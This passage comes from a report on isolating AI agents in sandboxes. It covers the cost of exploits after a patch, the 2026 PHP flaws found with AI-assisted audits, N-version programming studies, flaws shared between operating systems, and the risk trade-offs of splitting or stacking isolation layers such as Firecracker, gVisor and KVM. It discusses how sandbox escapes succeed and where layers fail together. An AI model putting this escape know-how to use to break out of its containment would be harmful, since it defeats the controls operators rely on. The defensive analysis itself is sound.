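Studying a published fix can make an exploit even cheaper. Suppose it reduces the cost in the invented example from $40,000 to $4,000, and each target that hasn't updated is worth $1,000 to the attacker on average. Four targets would then cover the cost. On a layer with 200 users, 98% would have to install the fix before attacking the rest stopped being profitable, compared with 80% for a $40,000 exploit.

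On October 21, 2026, the PHP project released emergency fixes for two critical flaws in its programming language, which an estimated 70% of websites use. The flaws let an attacker run code on a website's server without logging in. Researchers had found them in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). The release tested how quickly attackers could take advantage of a fix.

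Word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before they were fixed. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By October 26 attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but there were no reports of mass exploitation (SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, 2026).

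Defenders seem to have done better in the PHP case than with Microsoft Exchange in 2021, when attacks spread within a day of the patch. This shows that AI doesn't necessarily give attackers the advantage in the first few days, even when a flaw affects much of the web. But the case covers only five days, and criminals often return to old flaws, as they did in the ESXiArgs ransomware wave. Publicity also helped defenders, as did large organisations' willingness to make their own sites harder to reach.

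Unlike the PHP flaws, an escape is useful only to an attacker who already has code running in a sandbox, and a provider can update all of its own hosts. But escapes usually get less publicity, and a company that runs its own sandboxes may depend on its Linux distribution for the fix. After the Januscape announcement, a company with Ubuntu 24.04 hosts that needed nested virtualization might have waited 37 days for the standard update, more than seven times as long as PHP's users went without mass attacks.

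## Whether different layers fail separately, and ways to diversify

An operator waiting weeks for a fix could move its agents to another isolation layer, as long as that layer doesn't have the same flaw. Every kind of diversification depends on this condition, because two layers that always fail together protect an operator no better than one and cost more to run.

### Programs written separately that failed together

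Engineers sometimes try to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program, running all the versions at once and taking the majority answer. They call this N-version programming. It works best if the versions fail independently, meaning that a failure in one doesn't make a failure in another more likely.

The best-known test of this is *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Knight and Leveson had students at two universities work separately from one specification to write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a carefully checked reference program.

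Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, there would have been only about 127 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson first examined all involved students from both universities. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which sometimes gives wrong answers when a computer rounds numbers. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working alone make mistakes in the same places. They didn't blame the specification, which had already been corrected during an earlier experiment.

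Critics argued that a stricter development process would have removed most of these faults. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answers that nobody had shown this, and that a NASA experiment with 20 programs had also found that failures weren't independent.

The reply also shows that diversity still helped a lot. A single program failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, while groups of three that voted failed on 0.004%, about one-seventeenth as often. If failures had been independent, the groups would have failed on roughly 0.0001%.

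AI has made it much cheaper to produce many versions of a program. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. Of 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the initial tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Taking a majority vote among groups of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. This threefold improvement was much smaller than the one in 1986, although 68% of the groups never failed.

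Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Groups of three or five programs got 43% or 44% of the improvement they would have gotten if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30% when one model wrote every program in the group. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt. A company that uses AI to write a second isolation layer should therefore at least use a different model from the one that wrote the first.

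Attackers are harder to withstand than random tests because they can choose their inputs. In the 1986 experiment, 21 of the 27 programs failed on at least one input. An attacker who could find those inputs, and send a different one to each program, could have beaten both programs in 60% of the possible pairs. Voting prevents this because every program gets the same input. But someone who breaks out of gVisor can then use a different exploit on the host kernel. To stop that attacker, either gVisor or the host kernel must have no flaw that the attacker can find and use.

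Running two versions of a program is more useful in some safety systems because they can stop when the versions disagree. Knight and Leveson describe the flap controls of the Airbus A310, which disconnected if the outputs of two programs differed too much, and a Swedish railway system that turned its signals red. A sandbox escape usually produces no second output to compare with the first.

### Flaws shared between operating systems

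In *Analysis of operating system diversity for intrusion tolerance*, Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2013) examined 2,270 flaws that the US National Vulnerability Database published from 1994 to 2011 for 11 server operating systems. They counted how many flaws affected both systems in each of the 55 possible pairs.

| Pair of systems | Flaws in each | Shared flaws | Shared, leaving out applications | Shared, counting only flaws an attacker can use over a network |
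|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows Server 2003 and 2008 | 560 and 334 | 282 | 125 | 40 |
| Debian and Red Hat | 213 and 444 | 66 | 28 | 13 |
| OpenBSD and FreeBSD | 153 and 279 | 57 | 49 | 33 |
| OpenBSD and Debian | 153 and 213 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Debian and Windows Server 2008 | 213 and 334 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The last column also leaves out applications.)

Systems from the same family often shared many flaws, while systems from different families shared few. The most widely shared flaw affected six systems and was in how they handled TCP, a set of rules computers follow to exchange data over the internet.

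The results that Garcia and colleagues found encouraging are less so for sandboxes. In the paper's full table, nine pairs shared no flaws. Leaving out applications raised that number only to 10, and also leaving out flaws that an attacker can use only from inside the machine raised it to 18. (The paper's text gives slightly higher totals, 11 and 21.) An agent's code already runs inside the machine, so for containers the fourth column is a better guide than the last.

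A flaw that the database lists for two systems may need a different exploit for each, which would make them safer than the count of shared flaws suggests. But the count probably misses some shared flaws, because the person who reported a flaw may not have checked every system. It also includes only public flaws, and attackers may know of others.

### What isolation layers have in common

Firecracker and Kata with QEMU resemble two systems from the same family, because a flaw in KVM, such as Januscape, could threaten either one.

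Firecracker and gVisor have less in common. A flaw in KVM doesn't necessarily affect gVisor, and a bug in one of the host's system calls might help an attacker escape from gVisor without helping against Firecracker. But the two usually run on similar processors, so a side-channel attack could work against both.

Layers can fail together even if they share no code. Two programs that emulate the same network card follow the same specification, and their developers may misread the same difficult passage. Better tools for finding flaws can also raise the risk to every layer at once. Suppose two layers each have a 2% chance of a usable escape in a quiet year and an 18% chance in a year when a powerful new model appears, and the two kinds of year are equally common. Each layer's average risk is 10%. If the layers are otherwise independent, both fail in about 1.6% of years, rather than the 1% you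 would get by multiplying the averages.

### Splitting a fleet or stacking layers

An operator with two isolation layers can split its fleet (all the sandboxes it runs) evenly between them, or stack them so that code has to get through both to escape.

As an invented example, suppose each layer has a 10% chance per year of a usable escape, and an escape exposes every sandbox behind that layer. The table compares two cases: one where the layers are independent, and one where 4 of the 10 percentage points come from a component they share, such as KVM.

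| Arrangement | Average share of the fleet lost each year | Chance of losing everything | Chance of losing something |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Split, independent layers | 10% | 1% | 19% |
| Split, shared component | 10% | 4.4% | 15.6% |
| Stacked, independent layers | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Stacked, shared component | 4.4% | 4.4% | 4.4% |

With a shared component, both layers fail if that component does, which has a 4% chance. If it doesn't, each layer has a 6.25% chance of failing on its own, which brings its total risk to 10%. The chance that both fail is

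0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0625² ≈ 0.044

Splitting a fleet between two independent layers doesn't change the average share of the fleet lost to breaches, but it makes at least one breach more likely. This suits an operator that could survive losing half its fleet but would close if it lost everything. It harms an operator that would suffer the full damage from any single breach, such as a company whose agents can all read the same secret source code. If any breach would cost that company $10 million, its expected yearly loss is $1 million with one layer, $1.9 million if it splits its fleet, and $100,000 if it stacks the two layers.

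The quality of the added layer matters much more when splitting a fleet between two layers than when stacking them. If the original layer has a 10% yearly chance of an escape and the new one has a 20% chance, an evenly split fleet loses 15% a year on average, which is worse than keeping the original layer alone. Stacking the two layers still cuts the risk to 2%, assuming they fail independently.

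A shared component limits how much additional layers can reduce risk. Adding a third similar layer lowers the risk only from 4.4% to 4.02%, because the 4% from the shared component remains. Halving that component's risk lowers the two-layer risk to about 2.4%. An operator with two very different layers may therefore gain more from helping to find flaws in KVM than from adding another layer.

The example probably overstates the risk of a stack in one respect. An attacker needs working exploits for both layers at the same time, and Garcia and colleagues point out that someone may fix one flaw before the attacker finds the other.

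Operators can't easily check whether their own layers are independent. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't establish independence between programs when failures have to be extremely rare. Escapes raise a similar problem. If both layers fail in 1% of years, an operator would wait a century on average to see it happen, and at 4.4% the average wait would be 23 years. An operator would learn very little from a decade without a double failure, so it has to judge independence mainly from what the layers share.

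### Stacking unlike layers

Stacking layers has the clearest support from tests on agents. In Red Hat's test, only the combination of a microVM and a policy tool stopped both attacks. Red Hat also warns that a kernel exploit could defeat a policy tool that shares the agent's kernel. The operator therefore needs a layer with a separate kernel around both the tool and the agent.

The number of agents sharing the outer layer also matters. In *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, Perot and Chen (2026) demonstrate three agents in separate gVisor sandboxes, all inside one virtual machine rented from Google. An attacker who got through gVisor and then that machine's kernel could reach all three agents without attacking Google's hypervisor. The virtual machine mainly protects Google and its other customers. The operator's own agents benefit from both layers only if each has its own virtual machine,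 as in Red Hat's test.

An inner layer can also deny an attacker the access needed to escape the outer layer. Januscape needed administrator rights inside the virtual machine. Perot and Chen note that an administrator inside a gVisor sandbox has no such rights on the machine beneath it, so an attacker would have had to defeat gVisor before using Januscape.

Stacking isolation layers makes sandboxes somewhat slower to start. *Sandlock* gives approximate startup times of 100 milliseconds for Firecracker, 200 for gVisor and 300 for Docker without administrator rights. Starting gVisor inside a new Firecracker microVM might therefore take about 300 milliseconds. An agent that did this for 30 commands a minute would spend nine seconds of each minute waiting, though it could avoid most of the delay by keeping one sandbox open.

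Sandlock starts in about 6 milliseconds, so an operator could add it inside a microVM with almost no delay. It depends on the security of the kernel it runs on and can't replace the microVM, but it can restrict which files and websites the agent reaches.

Compatibility can be a bigger problem, because software has to work with every layer. Perot and Chen had to assign fixed network addresses to part of their system because Docker's usual way of finding services didn't work with gVisor's networking. They also had to allow extra kinds of network access so Docker could run inside gVisor. An operator that loosens a layer's settings to make the stack work may lose some of the protection it wanted.

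Stacking layers also adds code, some of which may run outside the sandbox with its own privileges. Knight and Leveson mention that extra components can make even redundant hardware less reliable. Suppose the added code brings a 1% yearly chance of a flaw that lets an attacker bypass both layers and reach the host. The risk with two independent layers would then double from 1% to about 2%, still much lower than the 10% risk with one layer.

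### Splitting a fleet

Splitting sandboxes between two isolation layers doesn't slow any one sandbox, so the main drawback is the extra staff time. The operator has to train people on both layers, follow security announcements for both, and test its agents' software on each. Its staff may also know each layer less well, as Schneier warned.

Northflank already runs several isolation layers, but it chooses them based on each job's needs, which doesn't necessarily spread the risk well. If every job that needs a GPU runs in a container, and those jobs handle the most valuable data, one container escape could expose most of what an attacker wants.

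A company that rents out sandboxes could randomly assign each customer to one of two isolation layers. In the invented example, each customer's risk would stay at 10%, and the company would be much less likely to lose everyone's data at once. But its chance of having to announce a breach would rise from 10% to as much as 19%, so a provider that worries mainly about its reputation might prefer a single layer.

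### Keeping a second layer ready

An operator can instead run nearly everything on one layer and keep another ready for emergencies. Garcia and colleagues describe earlier research on a program that used vulnerability databases to move a web service to whichever combination of software currently looked safest. An analysis of flaws from 2010 found that switching operating systems this way reduced how many days a service was at risk. One year of data is limited evidence, but Januscape shows why the approach could help.

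If an operator on Ubuntu 24.04 needed nested virtualization for its Firecracker service but could move its agents to gVisor in two days, its sandboxes would have been exposed for two days after the announcement instead of 37. Moving to Kata with QEMU would not have helped, because that setup also uses KVM, where the flaw was. A reserve layer is therefore most useful if it shares as little as possible with the main one.

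The reserve doesn't protect against a secret exploit until someone other than the attacker discovers the flaw.

To switch to a reserve layer when necessary, the operator also needs tested copies of its agents' software, enough suitable machines, and staff who have practised the move. Otherwise, it may hurry and make configuration mistakes that attackers could exploit. Running 5% of the fleet on the reserve layer all the time would reveal many problems early, and an escape from that layer would expose only that 5%.

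Providers such as Daytona and Modal, which already offer or are testing a second isolation layer, could let customers practice moving agents to it without building a second system. Agents that need GPUs would still be hard to move.

### Randomizing copies of one layer

Automated diversity, which Birman and Schneider proposed for monocultures, doesn't require learning a second product. Larsen, Brunthaler and Franz (2014) argue that online distribution and cloud computing have made it practical to give each customer a slightly different copy of a program.

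*Software Diversity* (Baudry, 2018) notes that all the main operating systems already diversify programs by randomizing where they keep things in memory. Another technique adds instructions that do nothing, in different places each time a developer builds the program, so an attacker can't rely on the position of the surrounding code.

Larsen, Homescu and colleagues explain in their survey, *SoK: Automated Software Diversity*, that diversifying software helps against a broad range of attacks because many of them need precise knowledge of the target. They compare the protection to cryptography, which also depends on making an attacker's success improbable.

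Suppose an exploit works only if the attacker guesses which of 256 equally likely memory layouts a host uses. One attempt on each of 1,000 vulnerable hosts would succeed on about four of them. Without randomization, it could succeed on all 1,000. If a host picks a new layout after each crash, an attacker who keeps trying will fail an average of 255 times before succeeding, so a provider that investigates crashes has a good chance of noticing the attack.

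How often the memory layout changes depends on the component. Each new microVM gets its own Firecracker process, and the host can randomize that process's layout at startup. KVM is part of the host's kernel and normally keeps its layout until the host restarts. Garcia and colleagues describe research prototypes that regularly restart each server with a newly randomized program. Restarting a host's kernel this way would mean moving or interrupting the sandboxes on that host.

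Randomizing a program's memory layout does little against logic errors that an attacker can exploit without knowing that layout. The Linux flaw in Red Hat's test was one such error, and its exploit worked every time on unpatched kernels even though Linux randomizes its memory layout.

Operators also have to combine techniques carefully, because techniques that are sound on their own can be vulnerable in combination. *Composition Challenges for Automated Software Diversity* (Davis, Larsen and colleagues, 2016) describes such combinations in systems that run several variants of a program together. Randomization can also complicate formal verification, because a company that wants a proof about the exact program it runs would need one that covers every variant.

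### Changing the kernel or the processor

An operator can also vary what lies beneath the isolation layer. Using different Linux distributions is fairly easy, but they share most of their kernel code, and Januscape affected nearly all of them. The distributions delivered the fix at very different times, which is a better reason to choose one with fast updates for the whole fleet than to split the fleet between fast and slow ones.

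Garcia and colleagues suggest that different releases of the same system could also provide diversity. They compared 17 releases of Debian and Red Hat and found that 85% of the 136 pairs shared no listed flaws. But the database of flaws sometimes omits old versions that have a flaw, which makes the pairs look more different than they are. Old releases may also have trouble with new hardware. For a sandbox host, using an unsupported release to get diversity would probably do more harm than good.

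A different kernel altogether would help more, judging by how few flaws Linux and Windows shared in Garcia's data. It would also take much more work, since Firecracker and gVisor are built for Linux. On developers' own computers, Docker Sandboxes already uses a different hypervisor for each operating system, but the versions may still share flaws in the code that Docker wrote.

The KVM flaws found in 2026 suggest how much varying processors would help. Januscape affected Intel and AMD processors, so splitting a fleet between those two would not have helped, while hosts with Arm processors would not have been affected. But Kim had also found a KVM escape on Arm. The flaw reported in November affected only AMD, so a split between Intel and AMD would have helped.

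An operator that uses two types of processor has to test its software on both and may need separate builds. This is manageable for some agents. Perot and Chen report that one of theirs also ran in gVisor on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer with an Arm processor. Programs available for only one type of processor are harder to move, and buying both types may cost more or leave machines idle.

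### Who would pay

The operators with the most to lose have good reasons to pay for their own stacking. In the hypothetical example with a shared component, stacking cuts the yearly risk of a breach from 10% to 4.4%. That reduction is worth about $560,000 a year to a company that would lose $10 million in a breach, but $56,000 to one that would lose $1 million, which is unlikely to cover even one engineer's salary.

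In their 2020 paper, Geer and colleagues cite economic models in which a firm should spend no more than 37% of its expected losses on security. For the larger company, which expects to lose $1 million a year on average, the limit for all its defences would be $370,000 a year.

Diversity across the market is harder to pay for, because many of the benefits go to other people. In the earlier invented market, an attack on a layer became profitable at 400 users and cost each user $2,000 on average. Suppose a layer has 410 users, and moving to one too rare to attack costs $3,000. Nobody would move, since moving costs more than the average loss from an attack. But if 11 users moved, the attack would no longer be profitable, and the $33,000 they spent would save the remaining 399 users almost $800,000.

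Insurers have a reason to close this gap. If all of an insurer's customers rely on one layer, a single exploit could produce claims from all of them in the same week. An insurer with customers on two layers gets the benefit of a split fleet without asking any customer to run both. It could therefore afford to discount premiums for customers on the less common layer, as long as that layer is about as secure.

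Geer and colleagues similarly propose that insurers consider a firm's market share as well as its size, and charge dominant firms in concentrated markets disproportionately more. They also warn that competition among too many insurers can weaken the pressure that premiums put on firms to improve security. An insurer that raised premiums for Firecracker users might lose them to a competitor.

Large buyers could use their contracts to create demand for variety. Governments seem well placed to do this because they buy so much software, but their buying habits often favour concentration. Rosenzweig cites a study that found Microsoft had 85% of the US government's market for office software, partly because agencies tended to stay with existing suppliers.

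Rosenzweig recommends buying from more than one supplier, but this might not diversify sandboxes, since E2B and Vercel both use Firecracker. A buyer would also need to check which isolation layer, hypervisor and kernel each supplier depends on.

Regulators could use stronger measures. Geer and colleagues suggest that promoting diversity could extend to antitrust law, and that some critical systems should stay disconnected from others. They cite a measure in a US defence bill that proposed this for energy infrastructure. An equivalent rule for agents might forbid the most sensitive ones from sharing hosts with other customers. That would limit the damage from an escape without requiring a new isolation layer.

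Any rule about concentration would need a way to measure it. Economists often use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of companies' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Geer and colleagues write that markets above 2,500 count as very concentrated. Five isolation layers with 20% each would score only 2,000, but if all five ran on Linux, the same market would score 10,000 when measured by kernel. A regulator that looked only at the layers' shares could conclude that the market was diverse, even though one kernel flaw might affect several of them.
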